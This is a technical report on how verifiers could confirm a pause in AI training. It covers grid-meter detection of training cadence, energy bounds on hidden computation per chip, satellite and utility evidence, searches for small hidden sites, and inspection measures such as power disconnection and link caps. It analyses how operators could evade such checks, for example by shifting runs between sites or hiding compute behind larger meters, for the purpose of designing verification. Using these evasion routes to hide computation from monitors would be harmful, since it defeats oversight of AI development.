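The best evidence that the line reaches a grid-side meter comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) analysed measurements of a real 100 MW AI training load, taken 30 times a second. Its current had clear components at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz, both within the tracker's band. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) report that a cycle of about 0.4 Hz in Dominion's records at first looked like a grid stability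 fault. Engineers noticed this swing without looking for training, so a detector designed to find it should be able to.

In the same record, the 0.4 and 0.8 Hz components vanished on 22 July 2025. Mishra and colleagues don't say why, but they note that the load's pattern can change completely every few days because operators change their schedules, training settings and ways of dividing the work. So if a component disappears on the day of an announced pause, the operator may only have reconfigured the run.

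The power swings in many real runs may also be too slow for the tracker. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that measured power swings in H100 training repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. The slowest are well below 0.3 Hz. The verifier could track slower swings by using longer frames. To follow a ten-second cycle as finely as the tracker follows a one-second cycle, each frame would have to last 160 seconds, and 36 overlapping frames would take about 49 minutes instead of five, which is still short compared with a two-week pause.

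Parshall has come closest to testing the idea on measured multi-GPU power. Parshall took power logs from training jobs on eight or 16 H100s, scaled the smaller ones up to 16 chips, and added them to recordings from meters on two research campuses. The jobs' power cycles repeated every 10 to 16 seconds, so Parshall used a different detector for slower cycles. In one fine-tuning job, the chips' power draw rose and fell almost perfectly together, and their combined swing was 96% to 97% of the sum of their individual swings. This supports the site-meter simulations' assumption that the chips' swings add up, at least for 16 chips.

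The test was harder than the simulations in one respect, because 16 chips were a small part of the load. They would draw about 26 kW with cooling, while the smallest campus meter carried about 250 kW. When the chips drew power from only one of the supply's three phases, Parshall found the jobs in nearly every hour, because the detector could compare that phase with the other two. A large site spreads its load over all three phases, and in that arrangement the detector mostly missed the fine-tuning job. At the smallest meter, it found a job with a larger power swing in every hour in winter and summer, but in only 3% of hours in March, because it had learned to ignore the campus's own regular cycles, which took up 63% of the frequency band that month.

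False alarms were harder to control than the simulations suggest. Parshall first tried a textbook threshold, which assumes that background power varies in the same way every hour. At one campus, it should have raised false alarms in about 0.1 of 120 hours, but it raised them in 37 to 110, depending on the settings. Thresholds learned from each meter's earlier recordings did much better, and most came close to the intended one alarm a day. A few still produced seven to 13 times as many because the background had changed since those recordings. Setting the threshold on more recent data did not reliably help.

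Parshall considers the results broadly consistent with those of Kimpson and colleagues. Both sets of results indicate that a training cycle can be visible at a meter far from the chips. But the power logs were software readings averaged over one second, which hides fast changes. The background also came from ordinary campus buildings, so the test did not compare training with serving.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to record a real multi-GPU run with an external meter, but in October 2026 they did not yet have the equipment. A single GPU is a poor substitute because it never has to wait for other GPUs. On the A100 they measured, the training cycle changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370. Kimpson's later experiment with a current probe also used a single GPU, so it does not show what a meter for the whole site would record.

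## How much hidden computation an energy total can exclude

Detecting a run's cadence may show that a cluster is training, but not how large the run is. A verifier needs the size when a promise forbids only training above a limit, which treaty proposals usually state in arithmetic operations. Every operation uses energy, and Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a verifier estimate the count by measuring the chips' power and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. They warned that this number depends on the workload, so the verifier might get only a "menu of options", with one count if the chips had been training and another if they had been serving models.

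In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an energy total cannot rule out. They assume that an operator has declared some work and that the verifier trusts its own meter but knows little else. On an A100, the energy total could be consistent with hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the chip can do at full speed in the declared number format.

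### One total, many workloads

The energy a chip uses over a period has three parts:

E = aD + cH + O

D is the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. An average declared operation uses energy a, and an average hidden one uses c. O is the overhead, the energy the chip uses whether or not it computes. The operator has stated D, and the meter gives the total energy, E. The verifier could solve for H if it also knew a, c and O, but it knows only a range for each.

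Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use, and the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Most of that spread came from the number format, which changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, because numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88. Fetching the data from the chip's main memory instead of its cache added only about 4%, though the difference should be larger in work limited by memory speed, such as decode.

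A circuit uses energy mainly when its bits switch between 0 and 1, so the values it processes affect its power draw. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that the same multiplication on an A100 could draw up to 67% more power with different values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the run that drew more power was about 4% slower, so the chip was not using the extra power to do more work.

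The energy per operation also rises with the square of the supply voltage. A chip changes its voltage along with its clock speed, and a power meter shows neither. Kimpson's group could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated from general knowledge of chips that voltage changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. On the A100, a declared operation then costs between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, up to the declared work at 2.19 pJ plus the highest overhead. If the work really cost 1.10 pJ and the overhead was at its lowest, hidden work could account for the difference. The most it could amount to is

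H = [(a₂ − a₁)D + ΔO] / c

where a₁ and a₂ are the lowest and highest costs of a declared operation, ΔO is the uncertainty in the overhead, and c is now the lowest cost of a hidden operation. Dividing by the number of declared-format operations that the chip could do in the whole period gives

energy limit = h(a₂ − a₁)/c + ΔP/(cF)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead in watts, and F is the chip's peak speed, 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

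To measure c, the researchers added known amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period and recorded how quickly the energy rose. An added operation costs less than an average one, because the chip uses the overhead energy anyway. For 8-bit operations, the cheapest kind, the cost was at least 0.51 pJ. The overhead lay between 59.8 and 101.0 W, including a 5% allowance for meter error, so ΔP is 41.2 W. A trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each draw 1 W, so the units cancel:

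energy limit = h(2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves

capacity limit = (1 − h)γ

where γ is the chip's speed on hidden work relative to its speed on declared work. It is 2 here, because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits.

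| Share of capacity declared (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

More declared work makes the energy total more uncertain but leaves less time for hidden work, so the worst case is where these two limits meet. This happens when declared work uses 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second, and the uncertainty in its power draw is 143 W. Adding the 41 W of overhead gives 184 W, enough for 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second at 0.51 pJ each. That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the chip does 8-bit operations faster.

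### Claims to be idle and claims to be serving

The preprint does not discuss idle claims separately, but its formula covers them. If the declared work is zero, only the overhead term remains:

41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

If a chip is declared idle, hidden work could therefore reach about a quarter of its capacity, compared with 1.16 times capacity in the worst case for a chip with declared work. A quarter is probably too high for a long pause, because the highest overhead reading came just after a heavy job and fell from 96.2 to 76.5 W over five short measurements. A chip idle for two weeks would not stay at that peak. Using the median reading for each idle state reduces the uncertainty to 23.9 W and the possible hidden work to 0.15 of capacity.

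The limit is easier to picture as training time. In their earlier study of site meters, the same researchers recorded about 370 W on an A100 that was training. If an idle chip draws at least 59.8 W and the verifier accepts an average of up to 101 W, the chip could train for at most

41.2 / (370 − 59.8) ≈ 13%

of the time, or less than two days of a two-week pause.

Checking an idle claim also doesn't require assuming that the declared work took place. Kimpson and colleagues make this assumption and leave it to other methods to check. If it is false for the chip at 42% of capacity, the 287 W that the verifier allowed for the declared work is available for other computation, along with the 41 W of uncertain overhead. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for about 640 trillion operations a second, more than the chip's maximum of 624 trillion, so the energy reading could not rule out any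 amount of hidden computation. A verifier would therefore have to confirm that the operator had served its customers before using energy to check a serving claim.

The energy used in serving is also harder to predict than that of the matrix multiplications in these experiments. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on H100s and B200s and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Energy per token also depends on the task. On a B200, the language model Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 J per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 J in reasoning, each at the largest batch size tested for that task. If an operator declared a billion tokens without specifying the task, the expected energy could be anywhere from 151 to 312 MJ, a range wider than the total for conversation.

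Idle time between requests adds to the uncertainty. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) replayed request records derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services on their own GPUs. Between 7% and 65% of the energy was used while a model was loaded but idle. Two services could therefore answer the same number of requests and use very different amounts of energy, depending on when the requests arrived.

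A pause agreement has to define "idle" carefully, because a GPU can draw more power while a program is loaded, even if the program is inactive. In one job that Lei and colleagues recorded, an L40S GPU drew about 110 W while a program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 W once the program had ended. In a separate test, power stayed high after 34 minutes of inactivity. If idle chips may keep programs loaded, the verifier has to allow for this 75 W difference. Requiring idle chips to have no programs loaded would remove the difference, but the operator would have to move any run paused in memory to storage.

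### How pessimistic the bound is

The bound is exact only if the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use the least energy they can in the same run. Kimpson and colleagues do not show that this can happen in a real run. They also use the chip's published peak speeds. With the speeds their own programs reached, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91.

To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, they ran pairs of ten-second jobs on another A100. Both jobs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did undeclared work. That job passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest job's average. The largest undeclared load that passed was 0.41 of capacity, when the declared work used 0.216. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared work, so the bound was too high by at most 0.31 there. Across all levels of declared work, the worst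 case on this hardware must be at least 0.41.

However, the 0.41 counts all operations, whether or not they are useful. The undeclared operations used 0.54 pJ each, close to the 0.51 pJ measured for multiplying zeros, which computes nothing. In another experiment, 8-bit versions of a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a real language model, used at least 2.53 pJ per operation on ordinary text. At 2.53 pJ each, the energy behind the 0.41 would have been enough for only about 0.09 of capacity. The 0.41 result therefore shows that a verifier cannot rule out a large number of hidden operations, but it does not show that a training run of the same size would go unnoticed.

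The bound also falls, to 0.66 in the worst case, if the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, which take more energy per operation and run at half the speed. Kimpson and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable because a developer training a leading model would very likely use 16-bit arithmetic. That is plausible for the A100, but DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an 8-bit floating-point format on newer chips, so a verifier should not rely on the restriction in every case.

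In one respect, 1.16 may be too low. The clock speed stayed within 3% during the measurements of declared work, but a real operator can change it. Different clock speeds and voltages could widen the range of energy that declared work might use, and perhaps reduce the energy that hidden operations need.

### What more access would add

A verifier can narrow the range by finding out how much energy the declared work should have used. Under one of the proposed inspection procedures, it could re-run some of that work on its own hardware and measure the energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far this and two further restrictions would lower the worst case. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

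| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed and with the same memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least 2.53 pJ, like those of the Pythia layer | 0.071 |
| The chip has the overhead of one in use, not of one that has yet to start a program | 0.059 |

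Re-running the work helps only if the verifier's hardware behaves like the operator's. The figure of 0.34 assumes the two differ by 0.05 pJ per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, which supports that assumption for identical chips. The worst case would be about 0.54 if the difference were 0.2 pJ, which might apply to chips from different makers.

The clock speed is a bigger obstacle. If the verifier does not know it, re-running the work leaves the worst case at about 1, hardly better than checking the number format alone. The operator could report the clock speed or promise to hold it constant, but no one can yet confirm either independently. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, because circuits radiate at the frequency they switch at. The researchers leave this for future work.

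The biggest improvement after that, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the hidden work, not from anything an inspector can observe. The assumption may also be too favourable to the verifier. Training consists largely of 16-bit matrix multiplications, which in the same study used at most 2.19 pJ per operation, including their share of the overhead. About 0.39 pJ of that was probably overhead, which leaves 1.8 pJ for an added operation. Putting 1.8 pJ into the formula, with hidden work in 16-bit numbers, gives a worst case of about 0.10.

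Most of the final 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly through a channel it trusted, the figure would fall to 0.030. Checking a claim that the cluster is idle requires much less access, since there is no declared work to re-run. At 2.53 pJ per hidden operation, the original 41.2 W of overhead uncertainty would then leave room for hidden computation using 0.05 of capacity.

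### From one chip to a site

All these figures come from one GPU model, the A100, in one cluster with one driver version. The A100 dates from 2020, and its energy use per operation will not carry over to newer chips, although the formula should. The readings came from the GPU's own energy counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory, but a verifier could not trust it at an operator's site.

An outside meter would also measure the equipment around the chips. Latif and colleagues metered an idle eight-GPU node at 1.86 kW. Eight idle H100s at 72.5 W each would account for only 0.58 kW of that, and the other 1.28 kW went to fans, processors, memory and other parts. If the verifier knew this overhead only to within a range of 10%, that would add 16 W of uncertainty per GPU, more than a third of the 41.2 W measured on the A100. Cooling and power conversion for the whole building would add more.

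Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to many chips, because an operator can divide the declared work among them as it likes. If the 0.059 held for every chip at a 10,000-chip site, the verifier could not exclude hidden work equivalent to 198,000 chip-hours over two weeks, or 590 chips running continuously. That may be acceptable under a treaty that limits only very large runs, but the verifier could not confirm a promise to stop all training. The energy total does not use the timing of the power readings, so the verifier could still search them for a training cadence, as Kimpson and colleagues did in their simulations.

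A meter on the declared chips also does not measure the power used by chips the operator did not declare. Parshall suggests comparing meters inside a site with the grid's record of the power delivered to it, which would limit how much electricity could go to hidden machines in the same building.

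## What can be seen from outside the site

A utility knows how much electricity it delivers to a data centre, whether or not the operator lets inspectors in. Satellites can photograph the building and measure its heat, and a developer may publish how heavily customers use its models. A journalist, a rival company or a foreign government often has no better evidence. An outsider can often tell from it that a large site has gone idle, but if the site stays busy, the outsider learns very little about whether it is training models or serving them to customers.

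### What a utility meter records

About 85% of US commercial electricity meters are smart meters, which log energy every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall. These readings are far too infrequent to follow a training cycle.

But it is fast enough to detect a real shutdown. At the 100 MW site described earlier, the servers would draw about 78 MW while training a language model and 12 to 18 MW when idle, so the load would fall by at least 60 MW within a reading or two. Hourly readings would show the same drop. A monthly total would be ambiguous, because two weeks at 78 MW and two weeks at 18 MW average 48 MW, which is also what a month of moderate use could average.

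If the operator switched the accelerators from training to serving, the readings would hardly change. They might begin to dip at night, but this would be only weak evidence of a switch because a training site can also have a daily cycle.

The utility's meter also counts the power used for cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres from public evidence, assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 to 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment at peak. The 78 MW of computing could therefore appear at the meter as 94 to 109 MW, and that 15 MW range is about as large as the whole load of an idle site. An outsider can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing the site's load with its load before the announcement, if the weather was similar.

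Sites that generate their own power are harder to monitor, because gas turbines can keep a cluster running while its draw from the grid falls. Parshall notes that US plants report their generation monthly. Those figures might eventually reveal the switch to on-site power, but a monthly total would combine the days of a two-week pause with days outside it.

### Who may read the meter

Few people other than the utility and its customer have the site's power readings. The figures that grid operators publish usually cover whole regions, where a drop of 60 MW is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand.

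In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government. Parshall, who mostly leaves legal questions aside, notes that commercial customers have less of this protection than households. Officials may also be able to get an administrative warrant, which permits an inspection under a regulatory programme without evidence of a particular crime. But the pauses of 2026 were voluntary, so it is unclear which agency could have asked for one. It would be simpler for a developer that wants the public to believe it has paused to ask its utility to release the readings. If the developer rents the building, the landlord may be the utility's customer and would have to agree.

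Privacy is a bigger concern when someone searches many meters for hidden sites. Parshall cites Sacramento's municipal utility, which gave police searching for cannabis growers lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued. A search for AI training could leave out homes, since even 16 accelerators with their cooling use about 20 times as much power as a typical American household.

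These methods don't help much in a country whose utilities refuse to cooperate. A government can also close its airspace to aircraft, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, but satellites don't need anyone's permission to pass over a site.

### Built, running or idle

Satellites differ greatly in how much detail they record and how often they pass.

| Images | Size of one pixel | How often | What an analyst can make out |
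|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, visible light (free) | 10 m | About every five days | Cleared land, new buildings |
| Commercial, visible light | 30–50 cm | When a customer orders one | Cooling units, generators, substations |
| Landsat 8, thermal (free) | 100 m | Every 16 days | Whether a large site is warmer than its surroundings |
| HotSat-2, thermal (commercial) | 3.5 m | Depends on how many satellites are in orbit | Which parts of a site are warm |

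Epoch AI recognizes AI data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. In images with 30 cm pixels, its analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

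These estimates measure a site's power capacity rather than its current use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site as operational, with 237 MW of power for computing. That figure comes from installed equipment and filings, so it would not change if Google stopped training there.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise concludes that visible-light images are better for tracking construction than ongoing activity. A finished site changes little from above, and cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. But images can expose false statements about buildings. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel does not seem to have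 neared completion until August. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would similarly use satellites to find large discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure.

Images can also show on-site generators, whose output the grid meter does not measure. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. An outsider can use the number of turbines to estimate how much power the site might generate for itself, but not to tell which turbines are running.

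Thermal images come closer to showing activity. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a thermal image gives a rough measure of power use. The British company SatVu has the sharpest commercial images. According to the European Space Agency, SatVu's first satellite recorded heat by day and night with pixels as small as 3.5 m until it failed in December 2023. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a Bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that was evidently running. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu says such images can show whether all or only part of a site is active, and which cooling systems are under load.

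SatVu mostly advertises its ability to show that a site has started up, as in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, which offers investors this proof for new sites. The nearest example of a slowdown is an oil refinery. According to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, SatVu released an image in May 2026 that it said showed India's Jamnagar refinery running at reduced capacity. There seems to be no published case of a satellite recording a data centre going from busy to idle.

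Thermal satellite images should in principle show whether the 100 MW site is training, because it gives off at least four times as much heat when training as when idle. But sun, wind and the type of cooling also affect how warm the equipment looks, so an analyst would want earlier images of the same site in similar weather. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality team, has examined a data centre in Atlanta with free Landsat 8 data, but a two-week pause could fall between two passes of that satellite. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) cites daily passes at under 7 m per pixel as achievable. Even then, each image would record one moment, and clouds would spoil some of them.

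More frequent satellite images would still not show whether a cluster is training or serving, because a satellite cannot measure heat precisely enough to detect a difference of a few megawatts.

### When the work moves elsewhere

Activity at a site may also drop because the operator has moved the training run elsewhere. The 980 GB checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights would take 13 minutes to cross a 10 Gb/s link, less than one interval of a utility meter. The run then needs free accelerators at the new site. If those accelerators were idle before, the new site's power load rises as the old site's falls, and someone with readings from both could notice.

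An operator with two busy sites could move the training run from the first site to the second and the customers' requests from the second to the first. Neither site's load would change much.

Outsiders also do not know of every site. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%). It often cannot tell who uses a site, because developers rent capacity under secret contracts. A sudden rise in load at a rented site might come from the developer's run or another customer's.

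Small sites are especially hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site has chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container.

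Data centres are even harder to find when they are deliberately hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that HotSat-2's sensor works at the wrong wavelengths to measure absolute sea temperature, and that deep, scattered units would warm the surface less. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Chip tracking also has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures showing that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have been traced to the companies that own them, and expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

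### Parshall's search for small sites

Parshall examines whether the power grid could reveal what satellites miss. The study separates completeness, which means accounting for every chip that could train a model, from correctness, which means checking that known chips do what the operator declared. It covers only completeness, so it could help show that a developer had moved work to a hidden site, but not that a known site had stopped training.

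The smallest hidden site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, and cooling adds around 60%:

16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

If it had its own meter, such a site would stand out because it runs day and night, while a typical business's average load is about half its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six typically averaged over 90% of their monthly peak. Utilities have found loads of this size before, as in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using about 20 to 40 kW by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the power it sent down its lines with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

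A site hidden behind a larger customer's meter is harder to find. Switching it on or off might still show up as a 26 kW step in the load on the feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. Each of a feeder's three wires carries around 2 MW, so the step is about 1% of the peak load on one wire.

Parshall's recordings all came from the two research campuses, none from a utility's feeder. At a Caltech meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused steps of 30 to 53 kW about once a day, so a single 26 kW step was often lost in the daytime. The step stood out at night, when the load typically varied by only 3 to 4 kW, but at a laboratory in Berkeley it did not stand out even then. Detection was much harder farther from the site. A detector at the main meter of a single building caught at least 99% of simulated switch-offs, but at the supply for the whole Caltech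 campus it did no better than chance when the site drew power evenly from all three wires.

Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line removes much of the background. On the Caltech network, this made the step five to seven times as large as the typical remaining variation, even in the daytime. But the method detects only changes, so a site that was already running when monitoring began would go undetected until it stopped or restarted.

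Because the grid data cannot identify every hidden site, Parshall calculated how many random inspections would find one. The study assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the site it hides, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site in the United States. A training run of 10²⁶ operations spread over two years would need about 130 such sites. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the number of inspections, n, must satisfy

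(1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year, or 40,000 if the operator chose much larger hosts.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they hold only if inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit it and meter data have already exposed every site behind a smaller host. In Parshall's test, a very simple check of monthly energy missed 17% to 26% of sites behind such hosts, which roughly doubles the number of inspections needed. If inspectors also overlooked half the hidden sites they visited, that number would double again.

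The timescale is a bigger problem for a pause. At 2,700 inspections a year, inspectors would make about 100 visits in two weeks and have about a 6% chance of finding one of the 130 sites. But few developers would prepare 130 secret sites to get round a two-week pause, because they could rent a data centre instead.

### Whether customers explain the load

If a site stays busy during a pause, its operator will probably say that the site is serving customers. Baker and colleagues suggest "sanity checks" on such claims, for example when an AI company says it uses $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. An outsider could check a claim about serving in a similar way if the developer published how much text its models generate.

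Suppose a developer says that the 78,000 H100s at the 100 MW site only run models for users, and that those models generate 5 trillion tokens a day, or 58 million a second. DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025 work out at about 1,070 tokens a second for each GPU in use. At that rate, the service would need 54,000 GPUs, leaving 24,000 unexplained. But a larger model or longer prompts could lower the rate to 740 tokens a second, and the same service would then occupy the whole site. An outsider who doesn't know which models are running, or how efficiently, could not tell whether the 24,000 GPUs were serving users or doing something else.

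A change in serving volume would be more informative than its level. If a developer moves thousands of accelerators from training to serving, customers should notice a change, such as faster answers or higher usage limits. If the cluster's load stays high and the service doesn't change, an outsider could reasonably ask what the cluster is running. The developer may have a good answer, because evaluations, synthetic data generation and its own employees' use of the models would not appear in public figures. No one seems to have tried this check on a real pause.

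### Which claims an outsider can check

Outside evidence is most useful for checking a claim that a site is off. Utility readings near zero on every grid connection, together with thermal images showing no warm turbines or cooling equipment, would strongly support the claim. The readings cover every hour, and the images help rule out power from on-site generators.

Showing that the site is idle is harder, because an outsider does not know exactly how much power an idle site should draw. The two estimates for the 100 MW site, 12 and 18 MW, differ by 6 MW. By Latif and colleagues' measurements, training adds about 0.76 kW per accelerator, so 6 MW could support training on 7,900 accelerators, a tenth of those at the site. A low load would therefore rule out training on most of the site but not on a small part of it.

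Outside evidence cannot confirm that a busy site is only serving models to users. Infrequent meter readings and thermal images look the same for serving and training, and the volume of public use can at most raise doubts about whether the site is only serving.

For a claim that no run exceeds a permitted size, an outsider can only calculate the most that the site could have done. If all 78,000 accelerators trained for two weeks at 400 trillion operations a second, they would complete

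78,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An outsider who trusted the estimate of the site's capacity could rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations at the site in those two weeks, whatever the accelerators were doing. A run of 10²⁵ operations would still be possible, as would a larger one that began before the pause or was split between this site and others.

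## Inspection procedures proposed for confirming a stop

Inspectors allowed into a site can collect much better evidence than a satellite or utility meter provides. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, an inspector allowed to read the code running on a chip doesn't need a sensor to work out what the chip is doing. How much access the operator will allow is often the harder question.

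The table lists the main proposals. Except in the last row, the times are estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024, assuming that governments are committed to making inspections work.

| Procedure | Claims it can support | Time needed | Cost to an honest operator | Trade secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the power | The site is off | Under a year | All work stops | Almost none |
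| Seals, cameras and chip counts | None alone, but they protect other evidence | Under a year for counts, under two for jointly watched gates | Low | Number and type of chips, layout |
| Caps on link speed | No run above a permitted size | Under a year | Some services slow down or stop working | Network layout |
| Registry of chip use | Only serving, or no run above a permitted size, if someone checks it | Under a year | Staff time and storage | Code, data and weights, if inspectors read them |
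| Re-running declared work | The same two claims | One to five years | Saving inputs, building a trusted cluster | Little, if the trusted cluster is secure |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | All four | Available now | Staff time | Whatever the staff reveal |

### Cutting the power

The simplest way to make sure a cluster is not training is to disconnect it from the grid and its backup supply. Inspectors can seal the switches, read the site's meter, check that the generators are off and look for heat with a thermal camera. They don't have to read code or enter the computer halls. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year.

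The drawback is the cost. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Spread over a five-year life, that comes to about $240 per chip for two weeks, or $19 million for the 78,000 H100s at the 100 MW site, not counting lost sales. Other computers in the building may also run services that people depend on, so Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI chips in separate buildings.

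The draft agreement uses disconnection as a fallback. If inspectors cannot be confident that a site's chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors continue to check that they stay off. An operator that wants to keep serving customers therefore has a strong reason to accept other kinds of monitoring.

An operator could also disconnect only the halls it had used for training, which would leave inspectors fewer chips to monitor. Either way, the checkpoint remains in storage, so the run can resume when the power returns.

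### Seals, cameras and a count of the chips

Inspectors would first check each chip's serial number against the operator's list, then seal the equipment and install cameras to detect anyone adding, removing or modifying chips. A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or moved a cable, though it does not prevent them from doing so. These measures do not show what the chips are computing, but they make other evidence more reliable, because a power meter or current probe is of little use if someone can bypass it or swap the chips it measures unnoticed.

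Inspectors have long experience with cameras and seals. The draft agreement cites figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals to inspect civilian nuclear sites. Data centres already have security cameras, so the extra cost would be small.

The draft's timetable is too slow for checking a short pause. Operators would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, but OpenAI's August pause lasted only 14 days. To check a pause that short, inspectors would need to count the chips before it began and learn of any move the same day.

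### Link caps that allow serving

Capping the speed of the links between groups of chips can make large training runs impractical while customers still get their answers. Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 H100s. With two bytes per gradient, each group has to send 810 GB and receive as much in every iteration. An iteration takes 6.2 seconds, so the traffic in each direction is

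810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

When serving, a group can read an estimated 40,000 prompt tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

Low-communication training can reduce the bandwidth needed between the groups to 13.1 MB/s if they exchange updates a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s), which would still slow such a run about a hundredfold, though they stress that the figure is an illustration. They also suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a wireless link as fast as a phone's might be enough for training.

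Loading the model through the cap would take 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to monitor those periods closely, since model updates could also pass through then. The cap might be too low for images and video. Serving has also changed since 2024, and the cap would prevent operators from sharing stored prompt caches across the site. Sending the 48 GB cache from the earlier example between groups would take more than four days.

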